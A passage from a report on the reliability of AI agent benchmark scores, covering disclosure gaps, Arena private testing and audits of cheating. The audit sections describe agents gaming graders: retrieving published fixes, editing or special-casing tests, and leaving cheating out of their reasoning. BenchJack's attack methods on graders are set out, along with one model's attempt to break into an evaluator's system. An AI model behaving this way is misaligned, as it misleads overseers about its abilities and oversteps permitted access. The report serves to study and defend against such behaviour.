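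WebArena shows what can happen without one. It has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and GitLab. When the researchers wrote, an agent called SteP led its leaderboard with 35.8%, more than double the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 points ahead of the next entry. SteP contained hand-written rules for the benchmark's tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, it added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address.

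A rule like this stops working if the site changes its addresses, and a long task may rely on many such rules. If a task relied on twenty rules, each with a 2% chance of failing, the agent would fail about a third of the time. On an unfamiliar website, the rules would not help. But SteP's developers wanted to build reusable procedures for tasks known in advance, and hand-written rules suit that aim. The 35.8% score is misleading only if it is read as a measure of skill on the web in general. Holding back a random part of the 812 tasks might not have corrected that impression, because the same six sites would have appeared in both parts.

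### Repeated runs, error bars and settings

Newer surveys have counted other things, so they do not show whether held-out sets have become more common. The largest, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), covers 628 papers that use language models as judges, a broader group than agent papers. Anand had two models classify what each paper disclosed and compared their answers with a human's. Only 20.0% of the papers reported whether the evaluation had been run more than once, or 16.7% by the human's reading. Between 46% and 67% reported uncertainty of any kind.

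Anand also estimated the smallest difference between two systems that these benchmarks can detect. With one judging model scoring answers from 0 to 5, it was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 improvements taken from published papers was 0.28 points. Some of those improvements may be real, but the benchmarks were too imprecise to show it.

Repeating a run helps only if the repeat generates a new response. Early in Anand's experiment, 99.8% of the repeat judgements were exact copies, because the service that relayed requests to the judges was returning their stored first answers. The judges seemed perfectly consistent until Anand noticed that the responses had the same identifiers.

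*FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential agent benchmarks whose original papers gave scores without confidence intervals: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld. Cost is a common reason for omitting them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of long research tasks, answers "No" to the checklist question about error bars because each agent attempted each task once. The paper does warn readers not to treat its results as a leaderboard, and an appendix gives the variation over four runs on six of its included benchmarks.

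Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about 10 points apart, for what seemed to be the same model, and could not tell which to cite after an afternoon of reading. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they then gave twelve benchmark papers a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for what each disclosed on five topics: the exact benchmark and grader, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures.

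Eight papers on agent benchmarks scored an average of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four older papers on benchmarks such as school arithmetic. None of the eight reported the cost of running the model or identified the exact software environment. The most precise paper gave only a label that its owner can later attach to different software.

The comparison with older papers is less solid. Leaving out the harness topic, which does not apply to the older benchmarks, slightly lowers the agent average, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the topic pulls the average down. The cost topic is a bigger problem, because one older paper earned full marks for reporting the computation used in training, while the SWE-bench paper also reported it and earned zero. Without either topic, the agent papers still average lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.71 for the older papers.

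One person scored all the papers. These were the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later ones that report results on them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They also describe "silent subsetting", which means running only part of a benchmark, usually to save money, without saying so in the paper.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of unreported variants comes from a leaderboard for chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. If one model scores D points more than another, it should win a fraction

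1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their contests. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased model versions at once and could decide which to release after seeing the scores. In samples of Arena contests from between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

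To estimate the effect, they simulated versions whose true scores varied around 1,200. The best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single version would on average. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for only ten versions, which does not match that result.) They also ran two small tests on the real site:

- Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.
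- Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

The 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But if a company tested 27 identical versions with margins like that and picked the highest score, that score would be about 21 points too high on average. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so the second pair probably did differ in how much Arena's users liked them.

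### The operators' reply and the later policy

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, a number that Singh and colleagues chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and adds that this bias fades as new votes arrive. For example, an 11-point bias falls to about 5.5 if the winner's 3,000 old votes count equally with 3,000 new ones.

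Part of the disagreement is about what to count. LMArena's 11-point figure counts only luck, while the simulation also includes real differences between versions. Picking a version that users prefer is not a statistical error, and LMArena regards it as a service to developers and their customers. But a company that can test 27 versions is more likely to find one that suits Arena's users than a company that tests one, and readers who do not know how many versions a company tested cannot see either kind of gain.

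LMArena also denied that anyone had special access. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed.

In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said that the version of Llama 4 they had listed was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly released version and promised to change their rules.

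Arena's current rules are in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated April 30. A company that lists a model shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If Arena tested a model anonymously, it marks the score as preliminary until enough users have voted on the released model. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised to do this only when a company tested more than ten versions in parallel. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

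Two of their other recommendations, a fixed limit on private versions and publication of every score, are not in the rules. Companies can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model before the test is complete. New votes can remove the luck from the winning version's score, but readers still do not learn how many other versions it beat.

### One week of launches in September 2026

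Companies also publish scores that they measured themselves, under conditions they chose. In the first week of September 2026, four companies released models with results on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. Anthropic reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and Meta 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, explains that these scores do not form a ranking because each company ran its own model and took many of its rivals' scores from leaderboards or earlier announcements.

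The table shows how much two scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ. The first three rows come from Marie, the fourth from Meta's *Muse Spark* page, and the last from Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* and IntuitionLabs, which reports a test by the evaluation company Vals AI.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | AutomationBench (business workflows) | 26.9% (Anthropic) | 50.3% (Meta) |
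| GPT-5.6 Sol | AutomationBench | 19.6% (Anthropic) | 46.7% (Meta) |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 68.3% (Meta) | 75.4% (Anthropic) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | OSWorld 2.0 | 32.0% (completed tasks only) | 66.9% (with partial credit) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.3% (Vals AI) | 90.8% (Google) |

Mixing sources can therefore make a model appear to lead when it doesn't. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 49.6% on AutomationBench in Meta's table, slightly below the 50.3% for Claude Opus 5. The same 49.6% would look like a lead of almost 23 points if compared with Anthropic's figure for Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench, the scores that Google and Vals AI report for Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by about as much as the improvement Google reports over the previous version, which scored 81.6%.

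Several choices contribute to such differences.

Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before acting. Meta's table compares Muse Spark 1.3 at "max" with Muse Spark 1.2 at "xhigh". On JobBench, a test of professional tool use, the score rose from 61.6 to 64.9, but the table does not show how much of the rise would remain at equal effort. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* methodology, from an earlier launch, uses rivals' scores at their highest settings where available and otherwise the "best available" result.

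According to Tenten, Meta ran DeepSWE in mini-swe-agent, a public harness, and Terminal-Bench in an internal one. Time and memory limits also affect scores. Osmani reports that some commenters suspected that a Terminal-Bench score relied on raised limits, but stresses that nobody has audited the claim.

In its methodology for an earlier version of Muse Spark, Meta averaged scores over 15 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified and four on SWE-bench Pro. On ZeroBench it reported pass@5, as that benchmark's leaderboard does. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so it raises the score, while averaging does not.

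**Tasks.** Meta also repaired the tests for three SWE-bench Verified tasks, which can change a score by at most 0.6 points out of 100. Larger changes to the task set are common elsewhere. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues studied include a "Mini" version of SWE-bench Verified with 50 of the 500 tasks. At a 70% pass rate, the standard error of a score is 6.5 points on the Mini version and 2 points on the full set.

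Marie objects when a company runs its own model with the newest harness, the highest effort and carefully tuned settings, then compares the result with older scores for rival models. She does not object to quoting a rival's published score, which may be fairer than running the rival's model in an unfamiliar harness.

### What a score should come with

A short statement with each score would expose most of these problems. The table draws on proposals from several of the sources above and on the errors described earlier in this report.

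| What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Number of models, prompts and harnesses scored on the test, including discarded ones | Selection bias |
| Number of times developers received results, and whether they saw total scores, task results or full records | Adaptive overfitting |
| Whether developers, training data or the agent could include or reach the tasks and answers | Contamination and some reward hacking |
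| Harness version, tools, effort setting, limits, attempts per task and cost | Gains from a better harness or more computation that readers credit to the model |
| Benchmark and grader versions, number of tasks, exclusions and repairs | Easier subsets and changes in the test |
| Number of separate runs, how they combine into the score, and a confidence interval | Noise that looks like progress |
| Score on held-out tasks, with the original agent's score on the same tasks | Gains that do not carry over |

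Suppose a developer raises an agent's score on 100 public tasks from 66% to 76%. In a statement, the developer reports that the team compared 40 harnesses on those tasks and read the failed attempts after each run. The developer also reports that on 200 tasks nobody had used, the original harness scored 66% and the new one 68%. Readers can then see that little of the 10-point gain carried over. If the two harnesses' results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the 2-point difference is about 3 points, so the new harness may be no better.

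Reporting cost matters because extra attempts can make an agent's design look better than it is. Princeton researchers used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, to compare elaborate published agents with a simple method that retried failed problems while gradually raising the model's temperature. The best published agent was not significantly more accurate than the simple method, and another cost more than 50 times as much.

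Software can fill in much of the statement automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi published a template for recording the harness version, run date, token counts and a digital fingerprint of the software environment. They also published small patches that add the template to two existing harnesses. The date is useful because a company can change the model behind a name without announcing it. But the template has no field for discarded variants, so a developer could complete it truthfully while reporting only the best of fifty attempts.

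Outsiders also cannot check how many variants developers tested when they run a public benchmark on their own computers. But the operator of a hosted test can count submissions. Arena, for example, already knows how many private versions each company has tested and could publish that number next to the score.

### Audit trails, costs and secrets

In an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes a disclosure rule for benchmark owners too: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, how the owners checked for leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it would include a separate score for them.

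Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped supporting in February 2026. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. The best score on the public set had reached 80.3%. OpenAI did not publish which tasks were broken, so that model's success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. Anyone with the model's task-by-task results could calculate the exact rate if they had a list of the broken tasks.

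The most common objection is cost. When the Princeton researchers wrote their paper, one full run of the agent SWE-Agent on SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000, so nine runs could cost more than $72,000. This is a good reason to make fewer runs, but most of the standard requires no extra ones. Counting variants and recording settings costs almost nothing, as does calculating a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of tasks, which *FlyAOC* does by repeatedly resampling its existing results. Hardy and colleagues estimate that choosing tasks more efficiently could cut the cost of ranking models across many kinds of work by up to 83%.

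Companies may also want to keep their prompts and tools secret, but they could still publish the number of variants, the budget and a fingerprint of the prompt. Readers could use the fingerprint to tell whether two scores used the same prompt without seeing the prompt. Secrecy is harder to defend when the benchmark is internal. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, and Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench. Ganhotra notes that nobody outside these companies can check such numbers.

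Keeping benchmark tasks private protects them from tuning and contamination but also hides any errors in them. The benchmark's owner can let outside reviewers inspect the tasks confidentially and publish how many they found faulty. The owner can also release the tasks after retiring them, which would let anyone check the old scores, though only after developers and buyers had relied on them.

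## Audits: passes earned without doing the task

A developer can disclose everything about a test run and still publish a misleading score, because the agent may have passed tasks without doing them. Auditors look for such passes in three ways:

- They attack the benchmark themselves to see what score is possible without solving anything.
- They read the records of real runs to see how often agents took a shortcut.
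- They rerun the same models with known shortcuts blocked to see how far the scores fall.

Auditors often use "cheating" for both reward hacking and looking up the answer during the test, without necessarily claiming that the model meant to deceive anyone.

### What an attacker can score

For *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, researchers at UC Berkeley built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks. The agent first reads the benchmark's code and maps the places where the grader relies on something a tested agent could influence. It then checks the design for eight classes of flaw:

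- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The answers are within the agent's reach.
- The grader runs code or data that the agent supplied.
- Text in the agent's answer can sway a judging model.
- The grader accepts loose text matches.
- The scoring rules leave gaps.
- The grader trusts output that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need.

Finally, the agent writes an attack and keeps improving it to score as high as possible without solving any tasks. The attack has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a tested model.

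BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so one benchmark-wide flaw could matter more than dozens of single-task flaws.

The researchers then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original attacks almost stopped working, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, only four of the repairs had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. The researchers blame basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader together, that a small code change cannot fix. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10%. On WebArena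 and OSWorld it reached zero, meaning that BenchJack found no further attacks, though a different attacker might.

Tests can remain weak even after people carefully repair them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a search that found wrong solutions that pass the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, released after a 404-hour repair, and for 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1. One wrong solution was a table of the queries that the tests check.

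BenchJack was instructed to find an attack and given a list of flaws to look for and time to study the grader, so none of these figures estimates how often agents cheat in ordinary runs.

### What the records of real runs contain

Hamin and Edelman's review used records that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already collected for other purposes. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, reviewer models checked each record against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

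On most benchmarks, agents rarely passed a task without doing it. On Cybench, where agents break into practice systems to find a secret string called a flag, CAISI found only four such passes, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by removing a check or adding code that suited only the tests. Failed attempts at this were much more common. All 14 models shown in one analysis tried to guess Cybench flags from clues in the task description, and none succeeded.

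The security company Dreadnode found far more cheating on Cybench. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty challenges. Each model attempted every challenge once under each of three prompts. The first had no rule about cheating, the second prohibited searching for the flag or solution, and the third listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A judging model, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer checked the records for cheating.

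| Prompt | Attempts with cheating | All passes | Clean passes | Pass rate | Clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 210 | 132 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Short ban | 18.6% | 204 | 174 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Detailed ban with threat | 8.5% | 185 | 174 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

(The middle row covers 21 models because one model's run failed.)

When the agents had a web search tool and no instruction against looking for solutions, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models tried it at least once. Many of the agents therefore broke no stated rule. The count also includes any pass whose record shows a sign of cheating, such as a search that named the competition, even if the search didn't produce the answer.

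### Could the agent have solved the task anyway?

An agent may look up an answer it could have worked out, so the share of passes that involved cheating can be much larger than the amount cheating adds to a score. In Dreadnode's audit, the pass rate was 15.4 points higher than the clean pass rate when there was no rule. Under the detailed ban, the same 22 models' clean pass rate rose by 8.3 points, which suggests that more than half of that gap came from challenges they could solve honestly.

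GPT-5.4, for example, passed ten challenges without a rule, but only two of them cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. With the short ban, it passed nine cleanly. They estimate that chance alone could change about four of a model's 23 results between runs, so the rise from two clean passes to nine is probably real.

Reruns measure the effect on the score more directly. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports tests at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and sells its own model, Composer 2.5. A judging model read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting, without seeing which attempts had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web. For the rerun, Cursor removed the projects' version history and blocked the internet except for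 software package sites.

Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% if it had failed every task whose fix it had retrieved. Assuming its other passes were unaffected, it solved about three quarters of those tasks without the fix.

The drop is only an approximate measure of cheating. The stricter settings also block ordinary web research, which could make the drop too large. A model can still use fixes it memorised in training. Cursor has an interest in the comparison, but its own model had the largest drop, and Jain says the company doesn't treat the standard score as reliable for Composer. Jain also recommends evaluations built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench.

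Blocking shortcuts can change rankings too. Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. With shortcuts blocked, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from 15th to eighth, although its score barely changed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a separate repair of SWE-bench Pro turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

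When the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had to decide how to count attempts in which the model cheated. METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, which would be too low if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because little evidence remained on the longest tasks. METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement.

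### Why the rates differ

The largest audit of real passes comes from Scale AI, which owns SWE-bench Pro. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,810 passes on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record contained evidence of a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. They put passes that were undeserved for other reasons, such as a weak grader accepting incomplete work, in a separate category.

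| Audit | Tasks | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench | Success using an online answer | 0.3% of all attempts |
| Hamin and Edelman | CVE-Bench (internal version) | Success without using the intended software flaw | 4.8% of all attempts |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 Cybench tasks, no rule | Any sign of cheating in a pass | 37.1% of passes |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | Fix retrieved | 63% of passes |
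| Luo and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | Deliberate violation | 0% to 73% of passed tasks, depending on the model |
| Luo and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Deliberate violation | 0% to 13% of passed tasks, depending on the model |

Some of the spread comes from different denominators. As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's 37.1% becomes 15.4%, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure for Cybench. Dreadnode also tested newer models, gave them a dedicated search tool and used a broader definition, but the two audits don't show how much each difference contributed.

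Tasks differ in how many shortcuts they offer. Fixes for SWE-bench Pro tasks exist in public projects, whereas people wrote the Terminal-Bench tasks by hand. Luo and colleagues cite a METR finding that o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on one set of research engineering tasks but only 0.7% on a more general set, possibly because o3 could see the scoring function in the first set.

Rules and access also affect how often a single model attempts to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, which have explicit limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. In Dreadnode's tests, the same model attempted to cheat on 56.5% of tasks without a rule and 8.7% under the detailed ban.

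It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. *AgentPressureBench*, described earlier, found that they did when agents could read a validation set's answers, but neither AISI nor Dreadnode found a clear relationship. In Scale's audit, the rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. It was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drops to better alignment, because the runs did not all have the same access to version history and the web.

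### A sudden gain on one benchmark

Adams and colleagues report that a model in training at Poolside gained about 20 points on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Staff suspected a reward hack because the jump did not appear on other benchmarks.

The task containers still held later versions of each project's code, and the agent had learned to find the reference solution there. After Poolside removed those versions, the agent looked for the original projects on GitHub. When Poolside blocked that site, the agent tried web archives and collections of software packages, though not every attempt succeeded.

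Training can strengthen such habits because a copied solution earns the same reward as an original one. In an early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), agents used exposed reference solutions in 12.3% of all attempts on a set of coding tasks, but in 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward and that training therefore encouraged.

A jump on a single benchmark is a useful warning sign that is easy to check for, but it would not reveal a shortcut that works on several benchmarks at once. Poolside later found similar leaks in other coding benchmarks. The company used repaired containers for its published scores. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* reports no significant reward hacking in those runs, based on checks by a judging model and manual review.

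### Tests that no honest solution can pass

The audits of ordinary tasks all depend on someone deciding whether the agent earned a pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that judgement by making tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The prompt tells agents to follow the instructions when the two conflict, so any pass counts as cheating.

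The researchers altered tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench by changing one expected result or adding a test that contradicts an existing one. For SWE-bench, they ran the original correct solution and an empty one against the altered tests, and discarded any task where either passed. Agents could read and edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited edits, and had up to ten submissions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test result had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. These rates measure how often GPT-5 cheats when following the instructions means failing the test. They don't estimate how often it cheats on ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed.

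AISI once made a task impossible by mistake when setting up a cybersecurity evaluation. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* leaves the tasks solvable and adds shortcuts that the researchers can monitor, such as a hidden solution. They don't need a judging model to detect when an agent opens one. The measured rates of shortcut use are lower bounds because agents may also find shortcuts that nobody planted.

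### Research or cheating?

Looking things up is part of most technical work, so a web search alone doesn't show that an agent cheated. On a Terminal-Bench task about path tracing, a method of simulating light in computer graphics, Poolside's agent searched for similar problems and found a small program on the author's website that was related to the task but not a direct solution. Adams and colleagues don't dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

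Other evaluators have tried to specify what agents may look up. Kouremetis and colleagues allow searches for general techniques and documentation, but not for the published solution to a challenge. For CVE-Bench, where agents attack a known software flaw, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* permits downloading the program's source code but not looking up analyses of the flaw. The old prompt banned searching for any additional details, although human researchers would normally inspect the source.

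CAISI's general test is whether the information would be available in the situation that the task imitates. A programmer facing a new bug can't read a fix that hasn't been written yet. But if the project has already released a fix, a good programmer would look for it. Copying that fix is good evidence that an agent can get a customer's software working, but poor evidence that it can work out repairs itself. Benchmark designers therefore need to state which of these abilities the score represents.

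On Terminal-Bench, the penalty for a shortcut depends on who took it. The maintainers score an attempt zero if the model looked up the solution, but remove the whole submission if the developer changed the benchmark or supplied task-specific help. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another had uploaded the test files with its agent, which it said was an accident.

### Instructions, blocked access and judging models

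Adding a rule against cheating to the prompt takes almost no effort and can work very well. On *ImpossibleBench*'s LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. However, o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the same prompt, and on SWE-bench, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Rules can also shift cheating from one method to another. In Dreadnode's audit, the detailed ban reduced attempts that used the web to cheat from 161 to 25. Attempts that searched the test environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20, and seven models that had not done this before began to do it. In seven attempts under this ban, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it. A clear rule is still useful because it makes it fairer to mark a violation as a failure.

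Blocking the web is more reliable, but some tasks need web access. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to download a video, and Poolside's test setup needed GitHub to install software. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, while its cybersecurity evaluations allow software installation and access to approved sites.

Blocking one route may also leave another open. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that stopped an agent from reading a hidden test in a project's version history. The recorded exploit failed when they replayed it, but in one in seven new attempts, the agent found another copy of the test elsewhere in the container. After they removed that copy, the agent did not reach the hidden test in any new attempt. They recommend checking a repair with new runs as well as a replay.

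In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance, although it didn't stop them from writing code that fitted only those tests.

Models used as judges can catch much of the cheating that gets through, but they are less reliable on complex tasks. In the same study, they detected 86% to 89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge missed evidence in records of more than 100 messages, so they added a pattern search and human review.

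People also disagree about these cases. Two of Scale's researchers classified the same 39 passes and chose the same category for 31. The judging models matched them on all 31, but this result doesn't cover the eight passes on which the researchers disagreed.

Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A judge that works from a list of known shortcuts can miss a method that isn't on the list, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge about their own judge. Poolside therefore still has people read samples of its agents' records.

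## Case reports: what old scores mean after a grader is found faulty

A grader can produce wrong scores even when no agent tries to exploit it. If someone discovers the fault only after the scores are public, readers need to know which scores and rankings they can still use.

How to interpret old scores after a grader is found faulty depends on whether the fault affects every system equally. Suppose a grader rejects all solutions to five of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and every agent on the leaderboard can solve those five. Each agent loses 5 points, the ranking stays the same, and anyone can correct the scores by adding 5. Now suppose the grader runs only if the agent ends its session with a particular command. An agent that always uses the command loses nothing, while one that uses it half the time may lose many of its passes. Adding the same number to every score won't correct this, because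 each agent's loss depends on how it ended its sessions, which can only be checked in the original records.

### A grader that ran on half the attempts

The grading fault mentioned earlier on τ-bench Airline, a test in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer, depended on the agent's behaviour in this way. Yangze Liu of Shandong University found the fault on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and describes it in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. HAL ran nine models in both Tool-Calling, a harness written for this benchmark, and Generalist, a general-purpose one. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database, Generalist's published accuracy was 0.30, or 13 points below Tool-Calling's. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work.

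The benchmark checks the database only when the agent ends the conversation by calling a terminating tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer ends it with a stop signal. The Generalist finished each attempt by sending a closing message and exiting. Unless it had already transferred the customer, the stop signal usually never came, so the grader didn't run and HAL recorded the attempt as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling attempts but only about 51% of Generalist attempts.

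Liu corrected this by replaying the agent's saved actions from each ungraded attempt on a fresh copy of the database and applying the benchmark's own rule, which required no new agent runs. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the 13-point gap closed.

| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, re-graded | Generalist's gain |
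|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

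Adding 13 points to every Generalist score would have been nearly double the right correction for GPT-4.1 and too small a correction for DeepSeek V3. The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before. With only 40 to 82 Generalist attempts per model, the remaining gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

The re-graded scores are a fair comparison of the two harnesses but a poor measure of ability. Most of the Generalist's gain comes from tasks where the correct solution only reads the database. The benchmark passes any attempt at these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could pass. On tasks that require changing the database, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, although all 23 newly passed attempts contain the required change.

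The benchmark's answer key also has errors. A HAL page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, warns of known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the page for the remaining 26, says that some of the excluded answer keys contradict the airline's policy, for example by including cancellations that the policy forbids.

### How far off the published score could be

Without the saved records, a reader who knew the share of graded attempts could still have worked out limits. If s is the published score and g the graded share, and the leaderboard counts ungraded attempts as failures, the score with every attempt graded must lie between

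s and s + (1 − g)

The Generalist's true score could have been anywhere from 0.30 to about 0.79 (0.30 + 0.49), and Tool-Calling's from about 0.43 to 0.45. The true difference could therefore have been anything from a 15-point lead for Tool-Calling to a 36-point lead for the Generalist. Because this range includes a lead for either harness, the published scores couldn't establish which was better.

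The agent's own behaviour determined which attempts reached the grader, so the graded attempts were not a random sample and their pass rate cannot be used to narrow the range. About 59% of the Generalist's graded attempts passed (0.30/0.51), but re-grading showed that only about 27% of the ungraded ones did. Its corrected score was 0.43, whereas assuming equal pass rates would have given 0.59.

### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

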